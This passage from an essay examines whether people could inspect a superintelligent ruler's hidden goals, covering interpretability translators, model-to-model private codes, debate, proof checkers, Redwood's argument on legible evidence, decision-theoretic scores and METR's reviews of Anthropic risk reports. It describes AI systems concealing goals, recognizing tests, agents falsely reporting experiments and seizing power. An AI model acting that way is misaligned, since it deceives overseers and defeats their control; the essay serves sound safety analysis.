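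Dingeto also built artificial cases in which he knew what each activation contained. In all five runs of standard training, the two models developed private codes, in which the second model relied on false statements. In an invented example, the first might write "she bought a mirror" whenever the customer had bought a lamp, and the second would learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". To expose such codes, he replaced the second model with a separately trained one. The rebuilt activation had depended on between 53% and 89% of the coded statements. With the replacement, it depended on between 8% and 23% of them, while true statements remained useful. People under a ruling superintelligence could run the same check if they had a second model with an independent history. Dingeto's remedy is to train the system under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read, which people could do only before the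 handover.

A translator can also answer correctly without getting the whole answer from the model's activations. Suppose a model is processing text about Japan, and someone asks the translator which currency that country uses. The translator might recover "Japan" from the activations and supply "yen" from its own memory, so its answer wouldn't show that the model had represented yen at all. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two translation methods on questions of this sort. With one widely studied model, the better method was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of the model that was given only the original text. When the researchers gave the translator knowledge that the model it was translating lacked, it often answered from its own knowledge.

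This could badly mislead a ruler's inspectors. A translator might recover "new hospital" from the ruler's activations and then add that the purpose is to relieve suffering, because that is what hospitals are for in nearly all the text it was trained on.

The same researchers found that translators mostly failed on models from a different family. On questions about currencies, one method's accuracy fell from 79% to zero when the translator came from another company's family of models. If people built their translator from an independent design to keep it out of the ruler's control, it might not be able to read the ruler's internals.

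Models seem to explain their own internals better than other models can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what the activations of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, respond to. They scored each description by how well it predicted the activity, with 1 being a perfect match. The small model scored 0.50 on its own activations. A version almost nine times its size scored 0.34 at best, and a similar-sized model from another company scored 0.21. This suggests that a copy of the ruler would be best at explaining the ruler's internals, but people who distrusted the ruler would least want to rely on a copy of it. An older model from the same family did almost as well as the small model itself, so an early relative of the ruler, saved from before the handover, might be a reasonable compromise.

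Those models needed special training to explain themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that when models are simply asked about themselves, their answers are very consistent from one time to the next, but describe other models about as well as they describe the model that gave them. So even a sincere ruler might give a generic account of its motives.

### Who checks the helper?

People would probably use AI helpers despite these problems, because nobody could read a superintelligence's internals unaided. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to training models to interpret other models. AI agents are also becoming good at safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether such agents could help people oversee smarter-than-human models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*,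 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the experiments behind it, in which agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

People might use a chain of helpers, in which they check a small model they understand fairly well, that model checks a slightly larger one, and so on up to the ruler. Each gap is small enough for the weaker system to follow most of what the stronger one does. But errors accumulate. If the chain has ten links and each has a 95% chance of passing on the truth, the whole chain has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰).

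Nobody has tested the upper links of such a chain. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans all include some version of models supervising models. He thinks this could work but sees no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent. He expects an abrupt change once models become better than their human supervisors.

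In another arrangement, called debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. One might argue that the ruler is a Steward and the other that it is a Keeper, and each can point out flaws in the other's case. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than telling one that survives an expert opponent. Irving gives an example from politics, though he uses it to make a broader point about checks and balances. As Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson would watch senators come and go from the chamber and call the vote when his side was ahead. This took great skill, but an equally skilled rival could have explained the trick in a sentence, and anyone could have seen that it was unfair.

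Debate is most useful when a deception has a weak point that people can understand once someone shows it to them. The Keeper's dependence on human labor might be such a point. A deception about a goal like Q might not have one, because neither debater could say what the nameless part of Q was. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think debate would fall short in the worst case even if it made AI assistants entirely honest, because the debaters might not know what the system under inspection knows.

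People would also have to decide whether the helpers were doing their job. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) offers a sensible standard. If a family doctor uses a model to help with a diagnosis, a good explanation of the model's answer lets the doctor notice when the answer is wrong. It doesn't have to convince the doctor that the model is right. If a helper that explained the ruler could meet this standard on small models with planted errors, that would be a good reason to prefer it to one that couldn't.

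But as models multiply, AIs increasingly run those tests too. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes agents that check other agents' interpretability research. Some agents claimed to have removed part of a model and measured the effect, but their code showed that they hadn't. The speaker argues that the field can't automate its research without also automating the evaluation, and that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluators. If people added another AI to check an evaluator, they would still need a reason to trust the new one.

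### Checking without following

Mathematicians can end this regress with a proof checker, a program that confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. For example, a rule might allow the line "B" in any proof that already contains "A" and "if A, then B". The check doesn't depend on what A and B mean, so the person running it doesn't need to know. The checker's core can be short enough for a determined amateur to read in full. A valid proof is equally good whether a Keeper or a Steward wrote it.

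AI systems wrote many such proofs in 2026. Someone who can't follow a proof can use a checker to confirm it, but they still have to read the theorem's statement carefully enough to know what was proved. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the AI proves this only for even numbers below a trillion. The checker would accept the proof because it correctly proves a weaker theorem.

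Nobody knows how to write the equivalent statement for a ruler. A checker can't accept "This system is benevolent", so people would have to replace it with something exact, such as "every district will always have at least three hospital beds per 1,000 residents". A ruler could satisfy this by emptying a district, since a district with no residents needs no beds. If people added that the population must not fall, the ruler could provide beds without doctors. They could then require doctors too, but each correction rules out a failure that somebody has thought of, and a superintelligence would be better than people at thinking of others.

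The statement would also have to be about numbers the ruler receives and sends out. A proof that its records will always show three beds per 1,000 residents has the same weakness as the footage of the diamond, because the records may be false.

Rost points out that the ruler might be the only one able to judge whether a measure captures what people value, because it would understand better than anyone how the two could differ. People would then need its help to write the statement they wanted it to prove. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* makes a similar distinction within AI safety research. It argues that automation will probably help with interpretability problems that have well-specified goals and machine-verifiable solutions, but that there is no good reason to expect it to help as soon with problems that lack them.

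Narrower proofs would still be useful. People could ask for a proof that the software around the ruler never sends an order to close a hospital without a human official's digital signature. That requirement is exact, and proving it would rule out one kind of accident or betrayal. The proof wouldn't reveal the ruler's goals or how the ruler might persuade the official to sign.

People can also get an answer from an experiment without following the ruler's reasoning. In the hospital test, inspectors only have to see whether the altered copy closes the hospitals. This works only if they can recognize the result. The copy might replace every hospital with something unfamiliar and give a million-page justification. The replacement could be better medicine or a way to keep people quiet, and the inspectors might be no more able to judge it than a medieval physician would be to judge a vaccination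 program.

### Misreading a Steward

People could also misread a good ruler. A Steward would need detailed knowledge of human weakness. To prevent a bank run, it would have to know which rumor would start one and who would believe it. To help a gambler, it would have to know how he talks himself into one more bet. To keep its officials honest, it would have to know what bribes each of them might accept. Inspectors who found all this in its internals could easily conclude that it intended to manipulate people.

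Such knowledge is very weak evidence of a ruler's goals, because any competent ruler would have it. Suppose inspectors would find it in 99% of Keepers and 95% of Stewards, and they initially think each kind of ruler equally likely. Finding it raises the chance that the ruler is a Keeper from 50% to only 51%. They would learn much more from how the ruler uses it. If 80% of Keepers but only 5% of Stewards regularly use it to choose announcements that will leave people with false beliefs, finding that pattern raises the chance from 50% to 94%.

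Even then, some cases would be hard to interpret. A Steward might tell depositors that their bank was sound when it was nearly insolvent, because the truth would start a panic and ruin them. An accurate instrument would show the ruler planning to deceive people, and the inspectors would have to work out for whose benefit. If their translator had learned about ruling machines mainly from fiction, it might get this wrong.

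A reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and take a Keeper for a Steward. A Keeper that needs a calm and healthy workforce might represent patients' pain, their families' worries and their children's prospects in as much detail as a Steward would, and a reader who saw all that detail could reasonably call it concern. The part of the Keeper's computation that connects this detail to the construction project might be small, and it could be the part that nobody understood.

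Inspectors can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Suppose they score how sinister each ruler's internals look. With a low threshold, they flag 95% of Keepers but also 60% of Stewards. With a high threshold, they flag only 5% of Stewards but also only 50% of Keepers. If the two kinds of ruler are equally likely beforehand, the results would mean the following.

| Threshold | Chance of a Keeper after an alarm | Chance of a Keeper after a clean result |
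|---|---|---|
| Low | 61% | 11% |
| High | 91% | 34% |

A clean result at the low threshold is fairly reassuring, but almost two in five alarms are false. That might be acceptable if people responded to an alarm by checking again. If they responded by rioting, the high threshold would be safer, although a Keeper would then pass half the time.

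## What could people do with what they learned?

Suppose the inspectors overcome every difficulty described so far. In the Keeper's fiftieth year, they find the construction project in its internals and correctly conclude that its concern for patients depends on the project. There may be only twenty inspectors, and everyone else can weigh their report against fifty years in which the hospitals stayed open.

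### Convincing everyone else

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a finding of this kind would probably fail to persuade people. The essay is about AI companies, where staff who catch a system doing something outrageous may be able to turn the incident into evidence that anyone can follow, and so get the company to spend more on safety or withdraw the system. Interpretability seems to offer such evidence before the system has done anything wrong.

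Redwood imagines a component that honestly reports a model's predictions. It reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that decision-makers would take drastic steps on that basis, however well supported the method was. It expects them to be just as unmoved by a deception probe that gives higher readings when researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape. It thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behavior that many people can understand if it is to convince enough of them.

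People who stay unconvinced may be reasonable. Suppose everyone starts with a 10% suspicion that the ruler is a Keeper, and the inspectors' tool catches 90% of Keepers and wrongly flags 5% of Stewards. After an alarm, the inspectors should raise their estimate to 67%. A shopkeeper who has never met them might think their work is as likely to be worthless as sound, and that worthless inspectors would raise an alarm half the time whether the ruler is a Keeper or a Steward. She should raise her estimate only to 22%.

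The Keeper's real conduct gives her no evidence about its goals, but the hospital test produces conduct she can watch. The inspectors could announce in advance that a copy of the ruler will close its hospitals and keep its shipyards running once it believes that human labor has no value, then change the copy's belief in public. Redwood accepts that malign reasoning read from a model's internals might persuade people if it also predicted what the model did, and this test comes close to meeting that condition.

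The demonstration could also be unfair. Redwood warns that researchers might be able to make any model look bad with enough effort. Suppose one alteration in 100,000 would lead even a Steward's copy to close its hospitals, perhaps because it now believes that they spread a plague. Inspectors who tried a million alterations would find about ten of these, and a film of any one would look damning. So they would have to publish how many alterations they tried and why they chose the one in the film. The belief about labor is a fair choice because it will probably come true.

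Even a fair film might not be enough. The ruler could truthfully point out that the inspectors had tampered with the copy's beliefs, and release its own film in which another copy keeps the hospitals open. One reader of Redwood's essay concluded, more hopefully, that interpretability researchers should get better at explaining why a suspicious reading is alarming. Better explanations would help with the shopkeeper's confusion but not with her doubts about who made the film.

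Evidence that convinces only a few people still has uses, according to Redwood. Company staff who accept it can change the safeguards around a model, and researchers can use a good detector to develop better training. The evidence might also trigger earlier commitments, such as a legally binding contract that acts as a bet between people who worry more about misalignment and people who worry less. All of this is much easier while people are in charge. After the handover, nobody can retrain the superintelligence, and no court could enforce a judgment against it.

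Redwood adds in a footnote that once AIs make the important decisions, they might respond strongly to evidence from the internals. But here the AI making those decisions is the one under suspicion, and it doesn't need an inspection to learn its own goals.

### Holding a ruler to account

Suppose the film works and the whole population believes it. Rost draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who divides accountability into three parts. An institution is transparent if outsiders can see what it does and why, answerable if some forum can make it justify its decisions, and sanctionable if somebody can impose consequences when it performs badly.

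Central banks show how the parts support one another. A bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, its governor testifies before the legislature, and politicians choose the next governor. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still question the governor, and if her answers are poor, politicians can replace her.

Rost claims that all three parts would fail under a far more capable ruler, because each depends on overseers who can judge performance for themselves. The legislators' economists can check whether inflation is on target, but people who couldn't follow a superintelligence's reasoning would have no good way to tell a sound justification from a clever excuse, and wouldn't know when a penalty was due.

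This seems right about transparency and answerability. A successful inspection would improve both, since people could compare the ruler's stated reasons for a decree with the computations that produced it. But sanctions would fail for another reason. Handover takes away people's power as well as their understanding, and an inspection can restore only the understanding. Rost's own example is a milder case, in which human institutions can legally suspend or dissolve a superintelligence with a limited mandate. Even then, he notes, a sanction works only if the system can't get around it.

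Some rulers have given up power when they could have tried to keep it. In 458 BC, the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator for up to six months. He dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But as Rost points out, a Roman dictator was only slightly more capable than his fellow citizens, lived among them, and would have faced consequences if he had stayed on. A superintelligence might resign too, but only if it wanted to.

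People could still object even if they couldn't impose a penalty. Rost describes a European procedure in which the European Commission has to review a proposed law if enough national parliaments complain that it oversteps the European Union's role, but may then go ahead anyway. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, such as strikes, and the Commission withdrew it. The Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked support among member governments, not because it accepted the objection. Similarly, a population that protested against the Keeper's goals might get its way if the Keeper had some other reason to give in, such as a need for willing workers.

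### When perfect knowledge is worth nothing

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better people can expect to do if they choose after learning it instead of before. The table gives invented scores for two decisions, one after the handover and one before it. Each decision has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a decision.

| Decision | Choice | Under a Steward | Under a Keeper | Average at even odds |
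|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the handover | Cooperate | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| After the handover | Resist | 60 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Before the handover | Hand over power | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Before the handover | Withhold it | 60 | 60 | 60 |

After the handover, cooperating is better under either ruler, because resisting a Steward wastes a good government and resisting a Keeper makes things worse. People who know nothing about the ruler's goals should therefore cooperate, with an expected payoff of 55. With a perfect inspection, they would still cooperate, getting 100 under a Steward or 10 under a Keeper, which also averages 55. The inspection is worth 0 because it doesn't change what they do.

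Before the handover, people who don't know whether the machine is a Steward or a Keeper should withhold power, which gets them 60. With a perfect inspection, they would hand over power to a Steward for 100 and withhold it from a Keeper for 60. The two are equally likely, so the average is 80 and the inspection is worth 20. People could make the same inspection of the same machine after the handover and get the same result.

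Even then, a weak inspection can be worth nothing. With these scores, people should hand over power only if they are more than 60% sure that the system is a Steward. If an audit catches only 15% of Keepers, about the best that Anthropic's auditor managed, a clean result leaves people just 54% sure. An alarm would give them more reason to withhold power, so they would withhold it whatever the audit found.

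An audit that never wrongly flags a Steward is useful only if it catches more than a third of Keepers. One that caught 42%, the success rate of the pooled AI agents, would raise the expected score from 60 to 62.6. An audit that caught 90% of Keepers and wrongly flagged 5% of Stewards would raise it to 76.

### What the scores leave out

Besides cooperating or resisting after the handover, people could quietly learn to run their own clinics and grow their own food. Suppose this would score 80 under a Steward, because much of the effort would be unnecessary, and 20 under a Keeper. At even odds it averages 50, compared with 55 for cooperating, so people who don't know which ruler they have should still cooperate. But people who knew they had a Keeper would prepare in this way, so a perfect inspection would raise the average to 60. The inspection is now worth 5, and it would be worth more if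 people could do more for themselves without the ruler's permission.

Some of these choices are private. A couple in the Keeper's ninety-fifth year might decide not to have a child if they knew what was coming. They couldn't save the hospitals, but the inspection would still have changed an important decision in their lives.

The scores also leave out how a Keeper would react to being discovered. Free information can't normally leave a sensible person worse off on average, since they can ignore it, but this assumes that nobody else changes their behavior because that person has it. Once its subjects know the truth, a Keeper may decide that the hospitals are no longer worth running and rely on force instead. If exposure reduced the score for living under a Keeper from 10 to 2, the average with a perfect inspection would be 51, which is worse than if people had not inspected at all.

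They might instead gain from exposing it. A Keeper that still needs fifty years of willing labor, and can't easily force people to work, might offer its workers a better deal. If that raised their score from 10 to 20, the average would be 60. The workers would have much more to bargain with if they made the discovery early, because they have ninety years of labor left in the tenth year and only one in the ninety-ninth.

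A small group that discovered the superintelligence's true goals could try to keep the discovery secret while preparing to respond. Its members would have to keep praising the hospitals and voting as before, and the superintelligence might still notice a change because it knows them better than they know each other.

Many people would want to know what kind of ruler they had even if they could do nothing about it, just as someone might want to know the truth about a parent who died long ago. If they would give up 3 points to find out, an inspection is worth 3 points to them even if it changes no decision. That is a good reason to inspect, but it justifies only a small risk of provoking a Keeper.

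Knowledge also matters for consent. A patient gives informed consent to an operation only if she knows what the surgeon intends to do and is free to refuse. An inspection before a handover could give people that knowledge while they could still refuse. If it came afterwards, they could learn what they had agreed to but could no longer withdraw. People born in the fiftieth year couldn't have consented even if there had been a good inspection in advance. And if a company's directors received the result and made the decision, most people alive at the time wouldn't have consented either.

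### The pets of a kind owner

Suppose an inspection proves that the ruler is a Steward. The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that its rule would still be a disaster, because people wouldn't be free.

He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are free only if nobody else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices. Power is arbitrary in Pettit's sense if those who hold it don't have to follow the interests of the people it affects, as those people themselves see them. Someone with such power dominates others even if he never uses it. A dog with the run of the house, for example, is still under its owner's power, because it runs about only with the owner's permission.

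Sparrow argues that a Steward that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, because a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. He admits that a machine that would certainly never want to harm anyone pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks people would still be dominated, since the machine could harm them if it ever did want to.

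On this view, an inspection could reveal what the ruler wants, but people's freedom depends on what the ruler is able to do, which they already know.

Pettit suggests testing whether people are free by asking if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people under a superintelligence to fail this test. They would try to please the machine, worry that their luck would run out, and find it hard to make plans. An inspection that gave them good evidence of a Steward could help with some of this. They would have less to fear and could plan for their grandchildren. They would also have no reason to flatter it if its concern for them didn't depend on flattery. Their daily lives might be much less servile, though their status would not change.

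The main reply to Sparrow is that being dominated by a Steward is far better than being dominated by a Keeper. A Steward would treat a woman with pneumonia in the hundred-and-first year, while a Keeper might leave her to die. Both rulers are masters under Pettit's theory, and rightly so, but anyone who had to live under one of them would want to know which it was. The theory explains what is wrong with having such a ruler at all, but it isn't meant to cover everything that can go well or badly in a life.

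Sparrow's objection has more force before the handover, when people can still avoid having a master. Suppose they subtract 30 points for the loss of freedom, so that handing over power to a Steward scores 70 instead of 100. With a perfect inspection, they would hand over power half the time, scoring 70, and withhold it the other half, scoring 60. The average is 65, so the inspection is worth only 5 points more than always withholding power. If they subtract more than 40 points, they should withhold power even from a proven Steward, and the inspection is worth nothing. Sparrow would presumably subtract even more, since he thinks that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

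### Could an inspection before the handover be trusted now?

AI companies already assess whether their models have dangerous hidden aims, and outsiders have begun to check the assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models the company had by mid-July. It concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's conduct is very unlikely. It bases this conclusion on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, how the company trained the models in question, and tests of their alignment. Claude, one of the systems being assessed, also reviews the assessment in the report.

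The Keeper's misalignment would show only in particular circumstances. Anthropic treats such cases separately in its risk report, and acknowledges that some may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also says that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

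METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

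So the reviewers were reassured by the model's limited ability to do harm, which makes it fairly safe whatever its goals are. A superintelligence capable of governing better than any human institution would not have that limit. People deciding whether to hand it power would have to rely on evidence about its goals, the kind of evidence METR found inadequate.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and a closer look might have been more reassuring or less. But METR had already raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since the model might have recognized them as tests.

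Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, which are mostly too vague to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce much more evidence.

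### What people would have to arrange beforehand

Inspecting a superintelligence before handing it power is useful only if people can act on the result, and they would need several things that take time to set up.

People would need inspectors whom the developer can't dismiss. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-level access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team in October, along with company computers and desks. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its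 supervisors. Inspectors of a ruling superintelligence would depend on it as METR depends on Anthropic, so an independent right of access has to exist before the handover.

The inspectors would also need to be able to publish what they found. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much greater access than for the earlier review. They could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The commercial reason is understandable, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, but readers still had to trust METR's judgment. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell competent evaluators from friendly ones. Before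 inspectors assess whether a system should govern everyone, people could settle which secrets its developer may keep.

Then they would have to decide what result would stop a handover, and who would judge whether it had occurred. This would be difficult. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold set by Anthropic. If the developer and its reviewers can disagree about a warning threshold when little depends on it, they will probably disagree more when a handover of power depends on it.

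A commitment to stop also has to remain in force until it is needed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic's current safety policy no longer includes the company's promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when rules turn out to be badly written, but it would defeat the purpose of the contracts Redwood has in mind, which must bind people who by then would prefer to go ahead.

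People could also miss the moment for an inspection. Rost describes how a superintelligence with a narrow mandate might acquire a broad one. Legislatures might keep giving it new areas because it had done well in the old ones. It might step outside its mandate in a pandemic and get approval afterwards because the intervention worked. Or it might find that it couldn't manage the water supply properly without also managing farming, and then trade. No single step would look like the handover, so a rule requiring an inspection "before the handover" might never apply. It would be safer to require an inspection before each increase in the system's powers, using tools that people had sealed in advance, and to require a vote to continue as well as to begin.

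All these arrangements assume that withholding power is a tolerable choice. In the example it scores 60, but it could score lower if a rival country were about to put its own superintelligence in charge. If it scored only 30, people facing even odds would do better to hand over power without any inspection than to withhold it, since they could expect 50. They would still gain from inspecting the system first, but they might think they had no time. An agreement among rivals to wait would keep the score for withholding higher, if each could check that the others were waiting.
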